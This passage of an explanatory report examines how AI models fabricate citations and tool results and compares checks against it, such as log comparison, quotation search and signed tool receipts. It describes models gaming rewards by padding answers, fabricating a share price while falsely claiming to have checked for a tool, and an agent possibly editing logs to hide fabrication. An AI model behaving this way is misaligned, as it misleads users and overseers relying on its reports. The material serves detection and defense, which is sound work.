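The base models look better than they are, because they seldom cited anything. The 73.7% figure also depends on corrections to the automatic citation checks, and the originally planned analysis gives 57.2%. Either way, asking for citations made the assistants fabricate much more. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

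Naboulsi also trained a simple grader that used only surface features of the citations, without checking whether the sources existed. It rated the assistants' answers above the base models' 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. This shows how a careless grader could encourage fabrication, but the study never changed the reward that a model received in training, so it doesn't show that this has happened. Naboulsi's own conclusion is "possibly, but not proven".

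Two of its results suggest that rewards were not the main cause. Naboulsi expected that if rewards had taught the models to bluff, fabrication would rise most on questions with obscure sources, but it didn't. Fabrication also rose most steeply in the first stage of assistant training, when a model copies example answers, then levelled off in the stages that use preferences and rewards. A simpler explanation is that the models learned to do what the prompt asked, whether or not they knew any suitable sources.

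### Checks used as training targets

When a court clerk checks a citation by looking up the case, the result doesn't change the model that produced it. But if a developer uses the same check as a reward, training will favour whatever passes, including ways of passing that the developer did not intend.

This has already happened with rewards for correct answers. In early experiments, Sun and colleagues rewarded matches with the correct answer, and the model began writing very long answers that were more likely to contain it somewhere. They switched to a score that penalises extra words:

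score = 2 × shared words / (words in the model's answer + words in the correct answer)

If the correct answer is "Marie Curie", those two words alone score 1. A 38-word answer that includes them scores 4/40, or 0.1.

*MaskSearch* (2025) reports a similar problem that was harder to fix. A reward for including the right words led the model to pad its answers with irrelevant information. Adding a penalty made the answers shorter, but the model then listed several possible answers within the limit. The team finally used another model as the grader, which worked much better.

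Some newer rewards for citations are harder to earn without retrieving anything. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a system that keeps a store of text snippets, each with an identifier that the model can cite. Part of the training reward comes from a lookup check that measures the share of cited identifiers that are in the store, so an invented identifier lowers the reward. If an answer cites five identifiers and four are in the store, this part is 0.8. If it cites none, this part is 0.

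A model could still get full marks on that part by attaching a real identifier to the wrong claim. Another part of the reward therefore depends on whether the snippets support each claim, which a language model scores as 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. This is a better target than appearance, but it depends on the grader's accuracy, and the models in Verma's test often accepted a page that didn't support the passage citing it.

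*Proof-of-Use* (2025) gives a model no reward for its citations if it answers without calling any tool. The training software also changes the evidence and checks whether the model then judges it more or less helpful, since a model that ignored the evidence would give the same judgment either way.

A check that a developer uses only for observation can gradually become a target too. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest missing artifacts. No version was rewarded for printing artifacts, but the choice still favours one that prints them whether or not it retrieved anything. The effect is probably much weaker than direct training, which adjusts a model thousands of times. To keep the check informative, the developer would have to leave it out of both the rewards and the release decision.

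### What makes an artifact hard to fake

Signalling theory, from economics and biology, explains why some artifacts should survive training better than others. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, a degree can show that someone is a capable worker even if the course taught them nothing useful. This works if studying is harder for less capable people, so that only capable people find it worthwhile.

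The general condition is:

cost to an honest sender < benefit of being believed < cost to a dishonest sender

Suppose being believed is worth $10. If a signal costs honest senders $1 and dishonest senders $2, both will send it, so the receiver can't use it to tell them apart. If it costs dishonest senders $15, only the honest ones will send it.

A model that has learned PubMed's format can print a field label like "PMID" as easily without a search as with one, so the label doesn't show whether a search took place. The same is true of copyright notices, date stamps and the opening line of a tool result.

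An identifier that matches its record is harder to imitate than formatting. A model that has fetched the record can copy the number. Without a search, it must have memorised the number, and more training can't easily teach it numbers for records that appear rarely or never in the training data. For an obscure article, searching may well be the easiest way to get the number right, and a model that searches is no longer imitating retrieval.

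A model can't learn to supply the correct PMID for an article that doesn't exist, because the registry has no record of it. This is the strongest reason to doubt that imitation will defeat every check, but it applies much more to references and court citations than to tool results. A code such as "a7c3f91b-2e8d" from a company's private database appears in no public registry, so an outsider can't distinguish a real one from an invented one.

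The risk of a later penalty can also deter false signals. Printing a false docket number takes no effort, but a lawyer who does so risks a fine. If being believed is worth 10 and the penalty is 200, lying stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught is above 5%. The penalty doesn't deter lying about details that nobody will check.

### Experiments with human liars

Psychologists use criteria-based content analysis to score a statement for features thought to be more common in true accounts, such as a large amount of detail. Like a format check, this method examines the statement itself. In a 2002 experiment, Aldert Vrij and colleagues taught some children and adults about the criteria, then interviewed them and others who had not been taught. Participants either told the truth or lied about a staged event. The liars who had been taught about the criteria raised their scores.

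In 2014, Galit Nahari, Vrij and Ronald Fisher studied details that an investigator could verify, such as a phone call or a meeting with a named person. They told some participants that someone would check such details, and this warning made it easier to tell liars from truth-tellers. Truth-tellers can respond by adding details that will check out, whereas liars have fewer to offer. A later meta-analysis of many experiments also found that the warning helped.

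The two results fit signalling theory well. Knowing the criteria helped liars more when only the form of their statements mattered than when a false detail could expose them.

The experiment on coached liars probably understates how well language models could learn to imitate the form of genuine output. Coaching a person takes one lesson, while training can give a model feedback on a huge number of attempts, and every copy of the model keeps what was learned.

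Warnings are also likely to work differently on models than on liars. A liar knows which details are false and can leave them out to avoid being caught. A model may be unable to tell reliably that a DOI it has generated is wrong, and a sentence about checking doesn't impose a penalty on it. In Naboulsi's study, asking for sources led assistants to invent more of them, whereas a careful liar would have given none. That prompt didn't mention checking, so it didn't directly test a warning. When another prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%, so wording can change a model's output without the threat of a penalty.

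Models are easier to check than people in one respect, because the operator of an AI system can keep a record of every search, while an interviewer has no complete record of what a suspect did.

### Whether fabrication is becoming rarer or more convincing

Developers may reduce fabrication before imitation becomes a serious problem, though the evidence is encouraging but uneven. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the rate of fabricated legal citations fell sharply and then partly rebounded. OpenAI reported large improvements between its two 2026 models, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 did worse than the model before it.

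Better tool use doesn't guarantee less fabrication either. Yin and colleagues gave their small model an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Before reasoning training, the model misused that tool or invented another in 54.7% of cases. After training, it did so in every case, although its score on a separate test of ordinary tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5. Its ability to follow instructions hardly changed, so a developer who tested only ordinary tool use and instruction following could have missed the problem.

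There is much less evidence on whether the remaining fabrications are becoming more convincing. Liu and colleagues measured the shift towards obscure cases across all of the newer models' citations, not just the false ones. One false citation in the study was "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". It has a plausible name, a court, a year and a pinpoint, and the volume and page lead to a real case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* But the invented opinions in *Mata* had most of these features in 2023, so this example doesn't show that fabrications have improved.

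Researchers could test directly whether models are learning to imitate the artifacts by collecting fabrications from successive models on the same tasks and comparing how many pass each check. Without such a test, the best guide is how models are trained. Current training methods suggest that models will learn the layout and boilerplate of tool results first, since some developers now train on that text. Models should take much longer to produce correct identifiers for obscure records, unless they retrieve them.

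How often models fabricate can matter more to users than how well they imitate the artifact. In the earlier hypothetical example, 10% of all outputs were fabricated, compared with about 1.6% of outputs that had the artifact. If models learned to imitate the artifact perfectly but fabricated only 1% of outputs, 1% of the outputs with the artifact would be fabricated. The artifact would no longer help users find fabrications, but users who trusted it would be misled slightly less often than before.

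## Checks that do not depend on appearance

A model can learn to write a convincing search result, but writing one doesn't add an entry to the harness's log or change the text of a published article. A check against such records works as well on a polished fabrication as on a clumsy one, but it requires access to a log, a source document or a key, which many readers don't have.

### Comparing an answer with the log

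A log check takes the model's answer and the harness's log, and gives a verdict on each claim in the answer:

1. List every action and value that the answer attributes to a tool.
2. For each one, look for a logged call to the right tool with the right settings, and make sure that the call succeeded.
3. Compare the value in the answer with the value the tool returned.

Suppose a user asks an assistant for the temperature in London and the price of Apple shares. The assistant has a weather tool but no tool for share prices. It replies that it is 14 degrees in London and Apple is trading at $193.67.

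| Claim | Log entry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| London is at 14 degrees | Weather tool, city "London", succeeded, returned 14 | Genuine |
| Apple is at $193.67 | None | Fabricated |

The share price of $193.67 comes from a real test described in *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Qwen3 32B gave that figure when it had no tools, and its written reasoning included a claim that it had checked for a share-price tool and found one. The log check would catch the fabrication even if the price happened to be correct.

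The first step is harder than it looks, because an honest answer may round a number or convert its units. The program Gurram used to score agents therefore accepts temperatures within one degree, unit conversions, and averages of the values a tool returned. It disagreed with the majority of the human annotators on 18 runs. When Gurram compared those runs with the correct tool results, the program was right in 16, the annotators were right in none, and two were ambiguous.

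A cruder comparison can do more harm than good. Gurram also tested a monitor that took about 7 microseconds per run and withheld any answer containing a number that no tool had returned. It withheld 62 of GPT-4o-mini's answers, but in a matching run without the monitor, the model got only 24% of those tasks wrong, compared with 56% of all tasks. The monitor chose poorly partly because it mistook list numbers and parts of dates for invented values. The error rates are rough because they come from the word-matching score that Gurram found unreliable.

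Checking a model's tool calls does not remove the need to check its results. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, describes a program that blocks calls to nonexistent tools and calls with settings the tool doesn't accept. It blocked all 322 faulty calls that ten models made, though Iyer identified the faulty calls using the same list of tools that the program uses. The program would not catch a weather report that a model wrote without calling any tool.

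### Searching the source for a quotation

A quotation check takes a quoted passage and the text of its source, and reports whether the passage occurs there. A plain search often misses genuine quotations, especially from PDFs. Imran and Solanky (2026), in *ResearchQA*, list some of the causes, including words hyphenated across lines, stray spaces inside words, letters joined into one character, and curly quotation marks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, also allow for differences in capitals and for an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation. A check that combines their methods would work like this:

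1. Take the source text that the harness fetched, or fetch it again.
2. Normalise the source and the quotation by making quotation marks and capitals uniform, separating joined letters, rejoining hyphenated words and reducing every gap to one space.
3. Search for the normalised quotation in the normalised source.
4. If it isn't there, remove all the spaces from both and search again.
5. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, split it at that point and search for each part.

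For example, if a PDF program has turned "complications" into "compli cations", the search in step 3 fails and the one in step 4 succeeds.

A plain search can class a genuine quotation as fabricated if the quotation leaves out text. *GRACE* (2026), a dataset of questions about Canadian law, describes a model that often joined the opening of a legal provision to the relevant subparagraph and omitted the text between them. The developers therefore searched for each fragment separately and removed a question only if at least one fragment was missing.

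Imran and Solanky used their matcher to test eight models on 100 questions about scientific papers. It found between 70.0% and 84.5% of the passages that each model cited. An AI grader barely distinguished between the models, giving each at least 4.7 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Some of the missing passages may have been paraphrases or badly extracted text rather than inventions.

How closely a model copies also depends on its instructions. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes a test in which models had to draw on parents' own words, but the prompt didn't ask for exact copying. In that test, 95.0% of DeepSeek-V3.2's quotations appeared word for word in the ten interviews, compared with 40.6% of Gemini 3 Flash Preview's. Ignoring punctuation raised Gemini's share to 59.4%. GPT-5.4 scored 46.9%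 in the same test. In a different task, where Zhang and colleagues told it to copy exactly, it gave a verbatim quotation for 98.3% of its claims.

A program can accept approximate matches to allow for paraphrase, but it may then accept errors too. *OpenNovelty* (2026) uses this score and accepts anything above 0.6:

score = 2 × matching words / (words in the quotation + words in the source passage)

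If the source has "The drug lowered the risk of stroke among men" and the model changes "men" to "women", eight of the nine words match. The score is 16/18, or 0.89, so the false quotation passes easily. *ChemQuests* (2025) describes a stricter threshold of 80% similarity, which kept 952 of 1,550 generated question-and-answer pairs. Its measure compares letters rather than words, but would also accept the change from "men" to "women". Comparing passages by meaning is riskier still, and Imran and Solanky rejected it because it would accept an invented quotation on the right topic.

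Scanned pages cause the opposite problem, because one misread letter makes an exact search fail. Faults in the check can also make genuine quotations look fabricated. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a database of plants and animals in which the search confirmed about 94% of quotations for the typical trait. Many of the failures were genuine quotations that came from a part of the database the program didn't search, or that contained quotation marks stored in a different form.

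Searching a source for a quotation shows whether the words appear there, but not whether they support the claim. When Zhang and colleagues tested models on medical guidelines, Claude Opus 5 gave verbatim quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but these fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. The guidelines usually contained enough support. When the team searched the sections the model had read for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%.

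### Citations by character position

Software can also prevent misquotation. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, GopherCite, which DeepMind trained to support each answer with a quotation from a web page. Once the model began a quotation, the software allowed only words that continued an exact passage from the page. If the page contained "teenagers Fred Jones" and the model had written "teenagers Fred", the next word had to be "Jones". Without this restriction, the model copied perfectly about 75% of the time.

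In some current tools, the model only chooses the passage and the software copies it. Anthropic's *Citations* describes one such feature for developers:

1. The developer supplies documents and turns the feature on.
2. The software divides the documents into sentences.
3. The model writes its answer and marks the sentences it is citing in a fixed format.
4. The software converts each mark into a position in the document and copies the text from there.

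In the documentation's example, the document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The citation for the colour of the grass starts at character 0 and stops just before character 20, so it covers the first sentence and the space after it. For PDFs, the software gives page numbers instead. Google's *Introducing LangExtract* describes a similar tool, which gives the character positions of every item a model extracts from a text.

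Anthropic guarantees that these citations point to real places in the documents. But the model still selects which sentence to cite, so it could cite one about the sky for a claim about grass.

The feature also can't cite images or scanned PDFs that contain no text. It doesn't cite a document's title or the notes a developer attaches to it, so a publication date taken from those notes would have no citation. It doesn't guarantee a citation for every claim, either. Its guarantee applies only to the separate data that the software returns, so a page number the model types in its prose could still be invented. Someone who reads the answer after a user has pasted it into another document can't tell such a page number from one the software returned.

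### Signed tool results

Anyone who can edit a log can hide a fabrication, and an agent that can run commands on the computer where the log is stored may be able to edit it. Signing each tool result makes such edits detectable.

One way to sign a result is with a keyed hash, a short code calculated from a message and a secret key. A toy version could multiply the message by the key, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. If the key is 61 and the message is a temperature of 14, the product is 854 and the code is 78. For 15, the code would be 42. A model that changed 14 to 15 would need the key to calculate the new code. It could easily work out this toy key from a single message and its code, but HMAC-SHA256, a standard keyed hash, has no such known weakness, and a random guess at its code would be right about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts.

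Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, applies this to AI agents. After each tool call, the harness writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and important facts from the output. It also includes hashes of the input and output, which are short codes that change if the text changes. It then signs the receipt:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(receipt number, tool name, input hash, output hash, time; secret key)

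The harness gives the model the tool's output and the receipt number but not the key. The model labels each claim in its answer with a receipt number, and a checking program verifies the signature and compares the claim with the receipt. An invented tool result has no valid receipt. Basu states that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the signature formula doesn't include that number, so the program would have to recount the results in the original output to detect the change.

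Basu tested the system on 1,800 written scenarios, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. It reportedly caught 91% of the errors, raised false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios and took about 12 milliseconds per response. Detection rates for the six kinds of error ranged from 94.2% for invented tool calls to 78.4% for invented sources. The six kinds were equally common, so the overall rate should be the average of their detection rates, about 87% rather than 91%. With either figure, if the probability of an error was 10% before a warning, it would be a little over 70% after one. Real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones.

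A keyed hash is of little use to outsiders, because anyone with the key to check a receipt can also forge one. A public-key signature avoids this by using a private key to sign and a published key to check. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a system that uses such signatures and keeps the private key in a separate program between the agent and its tools. In tests, the system detected all 200 receipts that Maxwell had altered.

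Comparing the receipts with the agent's prose was much less reliable. The checker judged 93.2% of 250 saved examples correctly, taking about 18 milliseconds for each, but was right in only 76.7% of 60 live runs. In those runs, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported answers but also flagged 13 of the 34 honest ones. Seven of the false alarms were for sentences in which the agent admitted that an attempt had failed. Without the receipts, the checker's accuracy in the live runs fell to 58.3%.

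Signed receipts also have limits that a better checker would not remove. They cover only calls that pass through the signing program, so an agent with another route to the internet could act without leaving a receipt. And if a tool returns false data, the system will still sign it.

### Proving what a website sent

A saved copy of a web page doesn't prove that the website sent it. The website and the visitor share the keys that protect messages on an encrypted web connection, so the visitor could forge a message from the website.

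A notarised connection solves this by bringing in a third party, the notary:

1. The visitor and the notary open the connection together, so neither can complete it alone.
2. The website replies as usual, and only the visitor can read the reply.
3. The notary signs a code that commits the visitor to that exact exchange.
4. The visitor shows someone else the relevant parts of the exchange and can hide passwords and other private details.
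5. That person checks those parts against the notary's signature and the website's identity.

The website doesn't have to change anything. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) used this method to prove what AI model services had sent to an agent. The first message typically took 15% to 80% longer than without a notary. The delay grew because each request repeated the whole conversation. By the 32nd message, responses took about twice as long as without a notary for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and nearly eight times as long for a small Mistral model. GPT-4o took 2.2 seconds without a notary, 3.3 seconds for the first notarised message and 7.3 seconds for the 32nd.

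A faster option is to send the exchange through a secure chip that signs what passes through it. This added only 1% to 20% to the time taken, but the chip handles the unencrypted text, so the method suits public information such as market prices better than private data.

The proof depends on an honest notary, and anyone who stole the notary's key could forge a proof. In Grigor and colleagues' version, someone could also present an old proof as new, or show only the exchanges that suit them. The visitor has to involve the notary during the search, so the method can't confirm a search already made without one.

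Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically which model produced an output. Such proofs are still far too slow for large models. Grigor and colleagues put the time at about 15 seconds per token for a network with only 61,000 parameters. Basu adds that such a proof wouldn't detect fabrication, because a model can run correctly and still produce a false statement.

### How the checks compare

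| Check | Cost | Access needed | Resistance to imitation | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Almost none | The output | Low | The artifact has the right form |
| Lookup | One query | A registry | Low for PMIDs, higher for random DOIs | The identifier leads to a record |
| Match | One query and some judgment | A registry with full details | High for obscure sources, lower for famous ones | The details belong to a real record |
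| Log | Milliseconds for software, longer for a person | The harness's log | High if the model can't edit the log | The tool returned the value |
| Quotation search | Very little once the text is available | The source's text | High for exact matches, lower for approximate ones | The words are in the source |
| Character position | Slightly more text for the model to process | The documents and the software's citation data | High | The passage is at that position |
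| Signed tool result | About 10 to 20 milliseconds in two studies | The receipts and a key | Very high while the signing key is secret | The tool returned the result and nobody has altered it |
| Notarised connection | 15% to 80% more time at first, then more | A notary during the search | Very high if the notary is honest | The website sent the text |

No check in the table can establish that the source is correct or that it supports the claim.

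### Readers who have no log

These methods make artifact checks largely obsolete for operators, because someone with a complete log has little reason to look for missing field labels. But judges, journal editors and Wikipedia volunteers usually receive only the finished text. A judge can order a lawyer to explain how a citation got into a brief, as Castel did, but a Wikipedia editor can't demand logs from an anonymous contributor.

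Signed receipts could help outsiders if they came with the text, but a user who pastes an answer into a brief or an article will normally leave them behind. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that Anthropic and Google already sign some of their models' reasoning, and that Google also signs tool requests. These signatures let the company confirm that nobody has changed the text when a developer sends it back, but they don't let an outsider verify where the text came from.

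An outsider without a log or key can still search a public source for a quotation. An accurate identifier helps even if a model could have memorised it, because the reader can use it to find the document.

Basu recommends a similar approach for agents whose tool calls the harness can't record. The checking program tests the format of the answer, opens every link, repeats any calculations, looks for impossible dates and compares important claims with a second source. This takes 200 to 500 milliseconds, much longer than checking a receipt. It can raise false alarms, because a genuine page may have changed or may block automated visitors.

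These checks don't help much with private information. If an agent reports a customer's bank balance, an outsider has no public source to search and would have to ask the bank or the agent's operator for the record.
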